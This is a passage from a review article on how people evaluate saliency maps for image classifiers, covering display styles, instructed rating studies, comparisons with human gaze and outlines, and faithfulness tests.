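Display style had no significant effect on its own, but it affected how much acceptance rose as the fit improved. A 0.1 increase in a map's IoU went with about 0.85 more accepted versions for contours and 0.80 more for heatmaps, but only 0.44 more for masks. Heatmaps and contours did not differ significantly, although participants rated contours as somewhat more mentally demanding.

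The comparison between heatmaps and masks isn't quite fair, because the nine heatmap versions varied two numbers and the nine mask versions only one. Contours and masks are easier to compare because they used the same nine intervals, and the gap between them was larger than the gap between heatmaps and masks. But a contour display with a low starting level still includes the inner curves, so the viewer sees a tighter region inside the wide one, while a mask at the same level shows only a single large patch.

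Display style seems to matter less when people do a task other than judging the fit. The review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) covered 68 user studies that measured how well people performed a task with saliency maps, and left out studies that only asked for opinions of the maps. Two of the 68 compared ways of drawing the maps. One found no difference between heatmaps and blurred pictures. In the other, some styles helped radiologists diagnose fractures more accurately than others did, but each style helped only the more experienced radiologists or only the less experienced ones.

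A larger test also found no significant difference in accuracy between colour scales. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) asked 455 people to judge from heatmaps in three colour scales whether a classifier's answer was correct. Overall accuracy was only 51.4%, close to chance, so the experiment was unlikely to detect a benefit from better colours. The result is also weak evidence about judgements of coverage, where the viewer can see both the object and the marked region.

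### Scattered maps and complicated outlines

Two other properties affected how many versions people accepted. One was how the map's values were distributed, which Zhao and colleagues measured with entropy. Entropy is low when most values fall into a few levels and high when they spread over many. A low-entropy map looks like a distinct bright patch on a dark background, while a high-entropy map has many intermediate values and often several vague regions.

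People accepted fewer versions of the high-entropy maps. The main analysis alone would be weak evidence for this, because the uncertainty around the overall effect was larger than the effect itself. But the effect differed significantly between the kinds of map and was strongest for overestimating ones. A second analysis, of individual choices, found a clear negative effect for both masks and contours. In the examples shown, a participant accepted only two versions of a diffuse map that extended beyond a rose hip, and six versions of a compact map that extended beyond a bird.

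The other property was the shape of the object. Zhao and colleagues measured its complexity by dividing the length of an imaginary rubber band stretched around the object by the length of the object's outline. A ball scores 1, and an object with many notches or protruding parts scores lower. People accepted more versions for complicated shapes, although the researchers had expected such shapes to make the judgement harder. The pattern didn't depend on the display style or on whether the map was too wide or too narrow.

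The researchers give no reason for this. Perhaps a simple shape makes small errors easy to see, as with the slightly oblong heatmap for the golf ball. A Grad-CAM blob can't follow the outline of a bicycle, so viewers may not expect it to. The experiment didn't collect written reasons that could confirm this explanation.

### Forgiving excess or finding a better fit

Overestimating maps may have had an advantage even with participants who did not tolerate excess highlighting. Raising the threshold shrinks the marked region, so some of the nine versions of such a map may have fitted the object quite well.

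Lowering the threshold also widens the region that a narrow map marks. Whether a wide or a narrow map fits the object at more thresholds depends on how quickly each map's values fall off from the centre. Suppose the object is round and the marked region is a circle centred on it. At the midpoint threshold, the wide map's region has four times the object's area and the narrow map's region has a quarter of it. Suppose also that a region fits if its area is between half and twice the object's, and that the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

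| How the values fall off | Wide map: versions that fit, out of nine | Narrow map: versions that fit, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly from centre to edge, like a cone | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Slowly at first, then steeply, like a dome | 1.7 | 0 |

Adjusting the threshold would favour the narrow map if the maps were cone-shaped and the wide map if they were dome-shaped. Real Grad-CAM maps are less regular than either. Zhao and colleagues calculated the overlap once for each map, at the midpoint, not for each version people saw, so their averages can't show how many versions of each kind fitted.

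Their second analysis helps by showing which versions people accepted. They fitted a statistical model that estimated the chance of acceptance from the display setting, the kind of map, its IoU and its entropy. For masks and contours, people were most likely to accept an underestimating map at low thresholds, where it is widest. Acceptance peaked at somewhat higher thresholds for partially overlapping maps, and at still higher ones for overestimating maps. Heatmaps showed a similar trend, and the lower limit, below which everything is dark, mattered most.

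These peaks show that people cared about more than coverage. Lowering the threshold can only add to the marked region, so the lowest threshold always covers at least as much of the object as any other. If people had not minded excess, they would have accepted the wide maps at the lowest threshold at least as readily as at higher ones. Instead, they preferred thresholds that removed some of the excess. Zhao and colleagues also note that a higher threshold shrinks the visible region of an overestimating map.

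Trimming can't explain everything, though. A map that is nearly all bright or all dark looks much the same at most thresholds, so there is little to trim. These maps still did better than diffuse maps, whose extent changes much more with the threshold. They should have done badly if people accepted wide maps only in versions that fitted well. The six accepted versions of the bird map looked alike, and all covered the bird and some of its surroundings. Another participant accepted eight of nine contour versions of a wide map for "hay", although the lowest curve ranged over almost the whole scale. The researchers picked these examples to illustrate their findings, so the examples show that people sometimes tolerate a lot of excess, but not how often.

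The most likely explanation is that people tolerate extra highlighting but prefer less of it when they have a choice. The difference between 3.59 and 2.41 reflects both this tolerance and the number of versions that happened to fit, so it isn't a reliable measure of how much more people mind a narrow map. A cleaner test would compare a region that is too large with one that is too small, with both having the same IoU as displayed.

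### Boxes that no threshold can trim

Strafforello, Rajasekar and colleagues (2022), in *Humans disagree with the IoU for measuring object detector localization error*, ran such a test with bounding boxes, the rectangles that object-detection software draws around things in a photograph. They made one box larger than the correct box for an object and one smaller, both with the same IoU. At an IoU of 0.5, for example, the larger box has twice the area of the correct one and the smaller box has half. More than 70 people, recruited from research groups and the researchers' peers, said which box they preferred or that the size didn't matter.

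People preferred the larger box at IoUs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, whether the object was small, medium or large. At 0.9, where the two boxes look almost the same, they had no clear preference. The researchers also showed people single boxes and asked whether they would accept them. People accepted the larger boxes more often at the three lower IoUs. People could not trim the boxes in either task, so the results support the view that they mind missing parts more than extra space.

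The same researchers also kept the size of the box constant and shifted it towards one end of the object. For objects with a distinct front and back, people preferred the box at the front, even though the IoU, which weights every part of an object equally, was 0.5 in both positions. This preference resembles the criterion about characteristic parts in Zhao and colleagues' instructions to their participants.

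A follow-up, *Aligning Object Detector Bounding Boxes with Human Preference* (Strafforello, Kayhan and colleagues, 2024), found that people may even prefer boxes that are too large to boxes that fit closely. The researchers took boxes from three widely used detection programs and multiplied their area by 0.5, 0.67, 1.5 and 2. They then asked 123 people which of the five versions, including the original, best identified the object, allowing more than one choice. People chose the enlarged boxes more often than the originals or the shrunken ones, even when the original fitted closely. For one of the programs, multiplying the area of every box by 1.5 reduced a standard accuracy score from 36.7% to 5.5%, and doubling the area reduced it to zero.

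A preference for roomy boxes applies only partly to saliency maps. A box just has to point out an object, and a roomy one does that without hiding the outline. On a saliency map, extra area may mean that the classifier relied on the background, and a viewer who ignores it will miss this. The extra area may also come only from Grad-CAM's coarse grid, in which case the viewer is right to ignore it. Viewers can't tell from the map alone which is the case.

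## Rating studies that tell people what a good map looks like

Zhao and colleagues gave their participants three criteria for a good fit because they wanted answers that depended on how people saw the maps, not on what people expected of a classifier. Researchers in several other rating studies also told participants what to look for, either in an explicit rule or through the wording of a question. Such ratings can show which map people prefer under that rule, but not which rule they would have chosen themselves or whether the preferred map is faithful.

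### Why researchers instruct raters

If one rater penalises missing parts and another penalises excess, we can learn little about either fault from their average score. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024), Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues tried to prevent this by training their raters. They recruited 24 people in India, aged 19 to 37, to rate explanations of how classifiers had labelled 1,000 images. The explanations came from 20 methods, 14 of which produce saliency maps, and five people rated each explanation.

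Before starting, the raters attended a session on deep learning, the explanation methods and the rating scale. Weekly meetings then cleared up any confusion. The researchers wanted the raters to understand the task in the same way and rate consistently. They also argue that a small group limits the effect of outliers and is easier to supervise, although the ratings may reflect the biases of a few people.

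One of their six questions was whether the explanation was "consistent with how I would explain the predicted class". Raters gave one star if it totally disagreed with their own reasoning and five if it totally agreed, so a high score on this question means plausibility by definition. The researchers then used the ratings to train a program to predict how people would score new explanations. Its scores will reflect whatever standards the 24 raters learned in their sessions.

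This kind of training reduces noise between raters, but it also removes some differences in what people think a good map is, which written or spoken reasons can reveal.

### When missing the object counts as good

Yu, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Opinion Score as a New Metric for User-Evaluation of XAI Methods*, adapted a procedure from tests of television picture quality, in which viewers score each picture and researchers average the scores. They recruited 31 people aged 18 to 29 with normal colour vision and used 300 photographs that they had distorted with noise, blur or a change in brightness. Each photograph had three heatmaps, one each from Grad-CAM, FEM and MLFEM. The last two methods use unusually strong activations instead of gradients.

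Participants saw the photograph, a heatmap, the true labels and the classifier's answer, and had 20 seconds to rate the heatmap from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). The task took each person more than five hours. The rating rule depended on whether the classifier was right.

| | Heatmap on the true object | Heatmap elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | Good | Bad |
| Classifier wrong | Bad | Good |

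Covering the labelled object therefore counts in a map's favour only when the classifier is right. This makes sense when a classifier labels a photograph of a dog "sofa", because a heatmap on the sofa explains the error well. But in many other mistakes, the classifier uses the right object and mislabels it. A classifier that labels a marsh wren "house wren" has probably used the bird, so a faithful map would highlight the bird, and raters following the rule would rate that map as bad.

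When the classifier was right, MLFEM had the highest average score, 3.24, against 2.92 for Grad-CAM and 2.94 for FEM. When it was wrong, Grad-CAM had the highest, 2.09, and the other two scored 1.93 and 1.96. The scores for wrong answers are all low, perhaps because the heatmaps often stayed on the true object. That would lower their scores under the rule, but it wouldn't make them unfaithful.

Participants also seemed to disagree more about heatmaps for wrong answers. The rule may have contributed, because it also includes a more general criterion that the highlighted content should correspond to the classifier's answer. Suppose the classifier labels a dog "boat" and the heatmap marks a patch of grass. Under the rule, the map is good because it is off the dog, but bad because grass doesn't correspond to "boat".

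Yu and colleagues removed two participants whose average scores were more than two standard deviations from those of their group. This is a reasonable precaution against careless raters, but it could also exclude a careful rater who applied a stricter standard than everyone else.

### Clear, accurate and not too broad

In *MorphoSHAP*, Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) gave participants instructions about the width of the marked region. Their method, also called MorphoSHAP, divides a picture into light and dark shapes and estimates how much each shape contributes to the classifier's answer. They compared it with Grad-CAM and with two methods that divide the picture differently, ShapBPT and PartitionSHAP. The 43 participants each saw 20 of the study's 150 ImageNet photographs.

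For each photograph, participants saw the correct label and all four heatmaps, and answered "Which heatmap provides the clearest and most accurate explanation?" They could choose one or two. The instructions told them to pick heatmaps that helped them understand the class and that marked the relevant pixels without being too broad to be informative.

MorphoSHAP received 60.1% of the preferences, well ahead of ShapBPT at 24.6% and Grad-CAM at 15.2%. These figures add up to 99.9%, which leaves almost nothing for PartitionSHAP, so it is unclear what they are percentages of.

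Participants could only compare the heatmap with the object and its label, so they couldn't judge whether it was "accurate" in the sense of being faithful to the classifier. The warning about breadth put Grad-CAM at a disadvantage, because its soft blobs easily spill over an object's edges. Participants in Zhao and colleagues' study, where two of the three criteria favoured coverage, had been fairly lenient about such spill. Prabhakaran and colleagues didn't include a group without the warning, so nobody can tell how much it lowered Grad-CAM's share.

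A second task in the same study suggests that the position of Grad-CAM's highlighting wasn't the problem. Before choosing a favourite, participants saw one heatmap beside a photograph masked except for the most important region, and tried to pick the object's name from four options. The visible area was the same size for every method. The shares of correct answers were as follows.

| Method | Correct answers |
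|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% |
| ShapBPT | 85.6% |
| PartitionSHAP | 81.6% |

People seldom preferred Grad-CAM's heatmaps, although its strongest region was at least as recognisable as MorphoSHAP's when both regions had the same area. Holding the area equal removes the disadvantage of a broad map, so people may have seldom chosen Grad-CAM in the preference task because its highlighting spread so widely, or simply because of how it looked.

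### Sufficiency, trust and what experts wrote

General questions let participants decide more of the criteria themselves. For *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) recruited 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. The students rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5: "The explanation provides sufficient information to understand the model's decision" and "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification."

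Each student rated 60 maps, one for each of 20 small pictures on each of three networks. The pictures came from two standard collections, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). The maps came from pixel-by-pixel gradients, not from Grad-CAM. The first network had ordinary training. The second had adversarial training, which uses pictures with small alterations designed to cause mistakes, and the third combined adversarial training with a step that smooths the network's internal activation maps.

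At the end, the students saw the three maps side by side and picked the most comprehensible. The table shows their judgements and two measurements that didn't involve them. Accuracy is the share of test pictures each network classified correctly. The faithfulness score comes from a variant of the deletion test that fills removed pixels with estimates based on their surroundings. In this variant, a higher score is better. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for clothing.

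| | Ordinary training | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Picked as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| Accuracy | 89.9%, 90.9% | 79.9%, 80.5% | 80.3%, 80.8% |
| Faithfulness score | 0.22, 0.20 | 0.21, 0.23 | 0.23, 0.24 |

The students trusted the most accurate network least, whereas the workers in Selvaraju and colleagues' study favoured the more accurate of two networks after seeing its maps. A good-looking map is therefore not a dependable sign of an accurate classifier. In fairness to the students, the adversarially trained networks were much better at resisting deliberate tampering, but the maps didn't show this.

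Faithfulness doesn't explain the ratings either. Adversarial training raised the average sufficiency rating by almost a point, while the faithfulness score fell slightly for clothing and rose slightly for animals and vehicles. The maps also came from three different networks. A speckled map of the first network may correctly show that the classifier reacts to scattered pixels. In that case, the students were marking down the network's behaviour rather than an error in the map.

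Their short justifications for the side-by-side choice resemble the reasons that participants wrote in the Debiased-CAM study:

- They often described the maps from ordinary training as "too noisy" or as "highlighting irrelevant pixels".
- They found the adversarial maps sharper but incomplete, and some wrote that these maps "miss structure around the object".
- They praised the smoothed maps for showing important features without much noise, and one comment was that they "better matches the object".

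Apart from noise, these complaints are the familiar ones about coverage, missing parts and irrelevant highlighting. Lay participants in the Debiased-CAM study objected to irrelevant objects, while the students objected to irrelevant pixels. The difference probably comes more from the maps than from expertise, since Grad-CAM produces smooth blobs and pixel-by-pixel gradients produce speckles.

In the quoted comments, no student asks whether a map reflects what the network computed, although people with this training would know that it might not. Bhusal and colleagues had asked which map was most comprehensible, which gave the students little reason to raise this. The paper quotes only a few phrases and doesn't count them, so other students may have done so.

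### Hiding what the map is supposed to show

A label can make a vague map look better than it is. Someone who knows that a heatmap is for "horse" may see a horse in a blob that covers both a horse and a dog. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Disentangling Hallucinations* by withholding the label until participants had committed to an answer.

For a model that matches pictures with text, a saliency map shows which parts of a picture match a prompt, such as "dog". Researchers studying these models found that a prompt for something absent from the picture often produces a map too. In a photograph of a horse and a dog, for example, the prompt "sheep" can highlight the animals. The model represents words as lists of numbers, and the researchers trace the problem to overlap between the lists for related words. If the overlap between "sheep" and "dog" is 0.6, and the map depends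 linearly on the prompt, then the map for "sheep" contains 0.6 times the map for "dog". Their remedy, orthogonal semantic projection, subtracts from the prompt's representation the part it shares with related words.

The study had 200 participants from 21 countries. It used 50 photographs, each containing at least two kinds of object. Five methods produced the heatmaps, each with and without the remedy. For each heatmap, participants answered "Based on the heatmap, which class is the model focusing on?" They chose one of two objects in the photograph or "None of them", and rated their confidence. The researchers then revealed the answer and asked how well the heatmap helped them understand it.

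With the remedy, people identified the prompt more often, felt more confident and rated the heatmaps higher, and all three differences were statistically significant. The identification task is a stricter test than an ordinary rating because participants can get it wrong. The rating that followed was not fully independent of this task, since someone who guessed "horse" and then learned that the answer was "dog" had a reason to give the heatmap a low score.

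This design also has a built-in criterion that participants never read. When the prompt is "sheep" and the photograph shows a dog but no sheep, the correct answer is "None of them", so a heatmap that clearly marks the dog fails. But that heatmap is faithful if the model responds to the dog when given the word "sheep". Subtracting the shared part replaces the question "what matches 'sheep'?" with another useful one, closer to "what matches 'sheep' and not similar words?"

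Bilgiç and colleagues checked faithfulness separately with insertion and deletion tests, which they scored using the original prompt. They subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score, so a higher result is better. The remedy raised this difference from 3.96 to 5.08 for Grad-CAM and barely changed it for another method, LeGrad (6.60 and 6.59). These tests suggest that the remedy did not harm faithfulness and sometimes improved it, which the participants' answers could not have shown.

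### Comparing ratings with tests of faithfulness

Kazmierczak and colleagues checked directly whether their raters gave higher scores to more faithful maps. They hid the regions each map marked as important, then those it marked as unimportant, and measured how much the classifier's confidence changed each time. If a map is faithful, hiding the important regions should change confidence a lot and hiding the unimportant ones should change it little. They repeated this with four ways of replacing the hidden pixels and calculated how well the results correlated with the ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

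| Replacement | "Consistent with how I would explain" | "Can be trusted" |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from surrounding pixels | 0.029 | 0.030 |
| Black patches | 0.111 | 0.108 |
| Uniform noise | 0.037 | 0.034 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.036 | 0.034 |

The highest of these correlations accounts for only about 1% of the variation in ratings. Asking about trust instead of agreement didn't bring raters any closer to judging faithfulness. Unreliable faithfulness scores may have weakened the correlations. Kazmierczak and colleagues also give a more basic reason to expect low correlations, which is that people can't see a model's inner workings and so can't judge whether an explanation matches them.

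Yu and colleagues found much higher correlations with ratings, 0.61 for insertion scores and 0.44 for deletion scores. The second figure is odd because a lower deletion score is better. Unless the researchers reversed the scale without mentioning it, the maps that people liked more tended to do worse on the deletion test.

The classifier's confidence could explain both figures. Both scores depend on the probability the classifier gives its answer, so they tend to be higher when it is confident. Classifiers are usually more confident when they are right, and participants, who could see whether the answer was right, gave higher ratings when it was. Ratings could therefore rise with both scores even if no participant noticed how faithful the maps were.

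## Regions people choose compared with regions the classifier uses

A rating applies only to the map a person saw, so researchers need new ratings for every new method. Some instead ask people to mark the important parts of a photograph once, without showing them a map, and then score any map by how closely it matches those marks. This saves work, but it only makes sense if a good map highlights the region people marked.

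When a saliency map highlights different regions from those people choose, the classifier may have relied on unsuitable parts of the photograph, the map may be unfaithful, or people may be wrong about which parts matter, as Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023) point out in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*. Comparing the regions can't show which explanation is correct, so, as Petsiuk and colleagues argued, it can't establish whether the map is faithful.

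### Benchmarks that stop at the object's edge

For *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, Mohseni and Ragan (2018) asked ten people to outline the area most important for recognising the object in each of 100 ImageNet photographs. The researchers combined the ten outlines, giving more weight to pixels that more people had included, and compared the result with LIME's maps for a standard network. The maps had a precision of 0.39 (roughly the share of the highlighted area that people had marked) and a recall of 0.58 (roughly the share of the marked area that the maps highlighted).

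Mohseni and Ragan interpreted the low precision as a sign that LIME highlighted irrelevant regions, such as two patches beside a cat. But they didn't test whether the network had used those patches. If it had, LIME was right to highlight them. The participants' outlines also couldn't show whether they considered the surroundings relevant, because the researchers trimmed every outline to the object's exact edge to correct for unsteady hands.

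Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, trimmed the outlines in the same way for a larger collection of 1,100 photographs, each marked by ten online workers. They say that they assume the maps are faithful and don't measure it. On animals, the workers often chose the face. The researchers then asked 200 other people to rate Grad-CAM maps of cats and dogs from 1 to 10. The ratings correlated more strongly with how well a map matched the workers' regions (0.43) than with how well it matched the whole animal (0.27).

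Like the participants in Zhao and colleagues' study, these raters seemed to mind missing parts more than extra highlighting. Mohseni and colleagues fitted a line to each kind of error. From the lowest rating to the highest, the line for missing parts falls by 0.31 and the line for extra highlighting by 0.12. But the error from extra highlighting was smaller to begin with, and as a share of their starting values the two lines fall by 58% and 46%, so the difference in the raters' attitudes may be modest.

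The raters were also lenient when a map marked only one of several animals in the picture. They gave no map less than 3. Perhaps they thought one dog was enough to justify the label "dog", and one may be enough for the classifier too.

### What people leave out when they rank parts of a scene

People may leave out useful surroundings even when nobody trims their choices. *Dissonance Between Human and Machine Understanding* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2019) compared human and machine choices in photographs of complex scenes. According to Müller and colleagues' summary, the experiment divided each photograph into 50 segments, and one group of people ranked the segments by relevance to the label, putting the parts of the labelled object first. The networks gave more weight to the surroundings than people did.

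A second group tried to infer the label as the segments appeared one at a time, in either the human or the network order. They needed fewer segments in the network order. For example, a tenth piece of a white hull adds little to the first nine, but a single piece of water could show the viewer that the white shape is a boat. The first group had identified the object correctly but had not chosen the parts that would best help someone else recognise it.

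Müller and colleagues doubt that this shows what people use when they recognise a scene themselves. Someone who has to rank segments will naturally rank those of the object before those of the background. In their own experiments, people could choose more freely, and the regions they chose included plenty of the surroundings.

### How the task and the picture change the match

In *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023) used three tasks to collect image regions from 25 people. They used 60 photographs, 20 each of objects (lighthouses and windmills), indoor scenes (offices and dining rooms) and landscapes (deserts and wheat fields). In one task, an eye tracker recorded where people looked while they categorised the photographs. In another, people deliberately looked at the parts that mattered for the category. In the third,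 they used a mouse to draw a polygon around the most relevant area.

The researchers compared these regions with Grad-CAM maps of a network trained on Places365, a collection of photographs in 365 categories. The match depended on both the task and the picture:

- For objects, the drawn regions were most similar to the Grad-CAM maps, and it made little difference which of the two gaze tasks people had done.
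- For indoor scenes, spontaneous gaze was the least similar.
- For landscapes, the similarity was equally low for all three tasks.

People can outline a lighthouse as a definite object, but no patch of sand is obviously the most important part of a desert. One person may outline all the sand and another an arbitrary piece of it. A poor match between a saliency map and people's outlines of a desert is therefore weak evidence of a fault in the map or the network.

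Gaze and saliency maps also differ in what an unmarked area means. People see sharply only near the point they are looking at, so they may never have inspected the areas a gaze map leaves unmarked. A network processes the whole photograph, and the unmarked areas on its saliency map didn't contribute to the answer.

### Recognising a picture from a twentieth of it

Müller, Thoß and colleagues then tested how useful the regions were. They kept the most important 5% of each photograph visible and covered the rest in black. Two versions showed regions people had chosen, one by deliberate gaze and the other by drawing. For gaze, they placed a soft-edged spot around each point where someone had looked, gave more weight to longer looks, added up the spots from all participants and kept the highest-scoring 5%. For drawing, they kept the area where the most polygons overlapped.

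The other two versions came from saliency maps of the same network, made with Grad-CAM and XRAI. XRAI divides a photograph into regions along visible edges and ranks them by the importance of their pixels.

In the first experiment, 24 people read a label such as "desert", saw a segment and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. Wrong labels could come from any of the other five categories, which made them easy to reject. Someone who couldn't identify a dark square as a computer screen still knew it wasn't part of a desert. In the second experiment, with 24 new people, a wrong label always came from the same type of picture as the segment, so a lighthouse might be labelled "windmill".

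The researchers also gave the segments to the network. The table shows how often people in the second experiment answered correctly, and how often the correct label was among the network's top five guesses. People would score 50% by guessing and the network about 1.4%, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

| Visible region | Objects: people | Objects: network | Indoor: people | Indoor: network | Landscapes: people | Landscapes: network |
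|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 96.0% | 35% | 93.8% | 0% | 87.1% | 5% |
| Drawing | 95.8% | 80% | 91.0% | 0% | 89.6% | 15% |
| Grad-CAM | 85.0% | 30% | 94.0% | 0% | 85.0% | 15% |
| XRAI | 92.5% | 50% | 83.8% | 0% | 80.6% | 0% |

People were good at recognizing what a picture showed from regions that other people had chosen. Their success with the computed regions depended on the picture. Grad-CAM often showed the bottom of a lighthouse or windmill and hid the more distinctive top, but in dining rooms it tended to pick the dishes on the table, which made the room easy to recognize. XRAI worked well for objects, but in rooms it picked chair seats, table legs and dark screens that were hard to identify. Both methods explained the same decisions by the same network, so a map that looks wrong to people may reflect the method more than the classifier.

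In a third experiment, 32 of the participants rated from 1 to 10 how well each segment showed its category. For objects, drawings averaged 9.7, gaze 9.4, XRAI 8.6 and Grad-CAM 6.7. Except for gaze, the order was the same as in the network's results.

The network recognised 16 of the 20 objects from the regions people drew, but only 6 from Grad-CAM's regions and 7 from the gaze regions. The gaze regions overlapped considerably with the drawn ones, and people found both equally easy. Müller and colleagues suspect that the network did worse on the gaze regions because they were broken into scattered blobs. If so, the test partly measured how well the network handles odd shapes on a black background, a problem the deletion test shares. A patch cut closely around a lighthouse may also reveal the lighthouse's shape. The higher score for drawn regions therefore may not mean that people found what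 the network used better than Grad-CAM did.

Five percent of the photograph was never enough for the network to recognize an indoor scene, such as an office. Its results for rooms and landscapes improved as the researchers enlarged the visible region in steps up to 50%. Its recognition of objects, such as a lighthouse, got worse as they enlarged the XRAI region beyond a tight area around the object.

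### Training maps to resemble human attention

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, tested more directly whether people look at what a network uses. They ran deletion and insertion tests on maps of human gaze, as if these were saliency maps. The maps showed where people looked while they either named the object in a photograph or explained why a label fitted it. The 144 photographs covered 18 categories, such as lions and umbrellas.

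For two image classifiers, the gaze maps were less faithful than Grad-CAM's. Gaze maps recorded while people explained an object were more faithful than those recorded while they named it, probably because people look at just enough to name an object but search more widely when they have to explain it. Müller and colleagues cite work by Liu's team as agreeing with their result for drawings. The team's findings on object detectors do agree, but its findings on image classifiers are the opposite.

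They then built HAG-XAI, a method that makes a saliency map look more like human attention without changing the classifier. Like Grad-CAM, it combines the classifier's activation maps with their gradients. It adds eight adjustable numbers that set how much positive and negative values count and how strongly to blur the gradients and the finished map. A program adjusts these numbers on training photographs to make the maps resemble human gaze as closely as possible.

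On photographs not used in training, the maps' correlation with gaze from the explanation task rose above 0.7. Their faithfulness to the classifier fell slightly in every comparison except the insertion test on one of the two classifiers. In the journal version, *Human attention guided explainable artificial intelligence for computer vision models* (2024), Liu and colleagues report that users trusted the maps more even so.

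With object detectors, HAG-XAI improved plausibility, trust and faithfulness. People in this study had searched street scenes for vehicles, and in most comparisons their gaze maps were already more faithful than the existing saliency maps. Liu and colleagues suggest that people and detectors rely on similar features, and that existing methods fail to show those features properly.

Their own breakdown of the method suggests a simpler reason for much of the gain. The table shows the results for one detector, Yolo-v5s. Higher is better in both columns.

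| Version of the method | Correlation with human gaze | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|
| No additions | 0.36 | 0.010 |
| Blur only | 0.67 | 0.081 |
| All additions | 0.69 | 0.084 |

Almost all of the improvement came from blurring a map that had been too fragmented. The human data helped to set the amount of blur, but this could work even if people and the detector used different features. Across individual images, the unguided maps' resemblance to human gaze correlated only weakly with their insertion scores (0.09 for one detector and 0.18 for the other), and it did not correlate significantly with their deletion scores for either detector.

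### Signs of AI generation that people miss

Matching human choices is an especially doubtful standard when the classifier is better at the task than people are. Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Images*, studied programs that detect AI-generated pictures. They cite earlier work in which people correctly classified only 61% of pictures as real or synthetic. Their four detectors averaged between 93.8 and 95.9 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy, although on different pictures.

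In their survey, 100 people looked at 52 generated pictures, clicked on one or two points in each that seemed to show traces of AI generation, and wrote why. The researchers drew a circle around each click and added up the circles to make a human mask. They compared the masks with maps from 16 methods using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps have the same pattern and 0 when they don't overlap.

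The similarity was highest for pictures without people. When a picture included a person, participants selected the person 69.7% of the time, mainly the face or hands. Müller and colleagues note in their review of eye-movement research that faces attract people's gaze whatever the task, so some of these clicks may reflect habit more than visible flaws. Similarity was also high for pictures from Midjourney, the most realistic in the set, and lower for those from the older DALL-E 2. The researchers conclude that the flaws people notice most in poorer pictures differ from the ones the detectors pick up.

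Poletti and colleagues also made separate masks for each kind of written reason. Even the best average similarity for any method and detector was low for most of them:

| Reason given for the clicks | Best average similarity |
|---|---|
| Background | 0.18 |
| Nonsense text | 0.22 |
| Perspective and lighting | 0.29 |
| Texture and details | 0.38 |
| Famous person | 0.43 |
| All reasons about realism | 0.46 |
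| All reasons about visual quality | 0.47 |

The researchers think the detectors combine many low-level features and don't isolate the separate flaws that people describe. But a mask for a single reason also contains fewer clicks and covers less of the picture, which alone could make it less similar to a broad saliency map.

Poletti and colleagues measured only plausibility, arguing that the original publications had already established how faithful the 16 methods were. This is a weak justification, because Tomsett and colleagues found that the ranking of methods can change even from one image to the next. Poletti and colleagues call the method closest to the human mask the most understandable, but a detector that outperforms people probably uses some cues they overlook, so a map that showed those cues faithfully could get a low similarity score.

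### When covering the object is a sound standard

Object coverage is most useful as a standard when the label names a single object that is distinct from its surroundings, such as a lighthouse. If a map for "lighthouse" misses the lighthouse, either the classifier relied on something else or the map is wrong. Good coverage is weaker evidence, because a method that doesn't reflect what the classifier used can also highlight the most obvious object in a photograph.

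A saliency map may not need to cover the whole object, even when there is only one. Müller, Thoß and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people telling similar bird species apart looked mainly at the distinguishing feature. A network could classify the birds from a smaller area when the researchers chose that area using human gaze than when they used saliency maps. Many Merlin users likewise wanted heatmaps that highlight a few distinctive features.

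A desert or an office may have no single object for a map to cover. A benchmark could include the surroundings that people choose, but 5% of an office image was enough for people and not enough for the network, so a map limited to the region people chose might leave out most of what the network needed.

Surroundings can also affect a classifier's output when the label does name an object. Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues cite networks that fail to recognise cows on a beach, or that report sheep on green hillsides where there are none. A map that marks the grass could accurately show what led to the second mistake, even though the image contains no sheep. They also mention skin disease classifiers that reacted to the presence of fingers or lips. Someone asked to outline the diseased skin would have no reason to include a healthy finger, so a map that revealed this shortcut would score worse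 against that outline.

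## Whether reading the maps helps people predict the classifier

Someone who has learned from saliency maps what a classifier relies on should be able to predict what it will do with a new photograph. Researchers use this task to test understanding because a prediction, unlike a rating, can be wrong. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call it forward simulation in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* They count accurate prediction as evidence of understanding, but they think a person who understands a classifier should also be able to describe its rule.

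A person can fail this test because the map misrepresents the classifier, or because they draw the wrong conclusion from a faithful map. The score alone doesn't show which happened.

### Will the network find the cat?

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) reports an early test with 64 people who had a technical background. The network recognised 20 kinds of object. For each of 14 new photographs, participants studied 12 similar examples and predicted whether the network would recognise a cat (seven photographs) or a horse (the other seven). They also listed two or three features they thought the network used and two or three they thought it ignored. They earned 50 pence for each correct prediction.

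The network had correctly found the animal in six of the 12 examples, missed it in three, and reported an animal that wasn't there in the other three. Half of the participants saw a saliency map beside each example, and half of each group also saw the network's scores for its top ten labels. Nobody saw a map of the new photograph, so participants had to apply what they had learned from the examples.

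The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation. This method takes the network's score for a label and passes it back through the layers, dividing it at each step among the units that contributed to it, until every pixel has a share. Red marks pixels that count for the label, and blue marks pixels that count against it.

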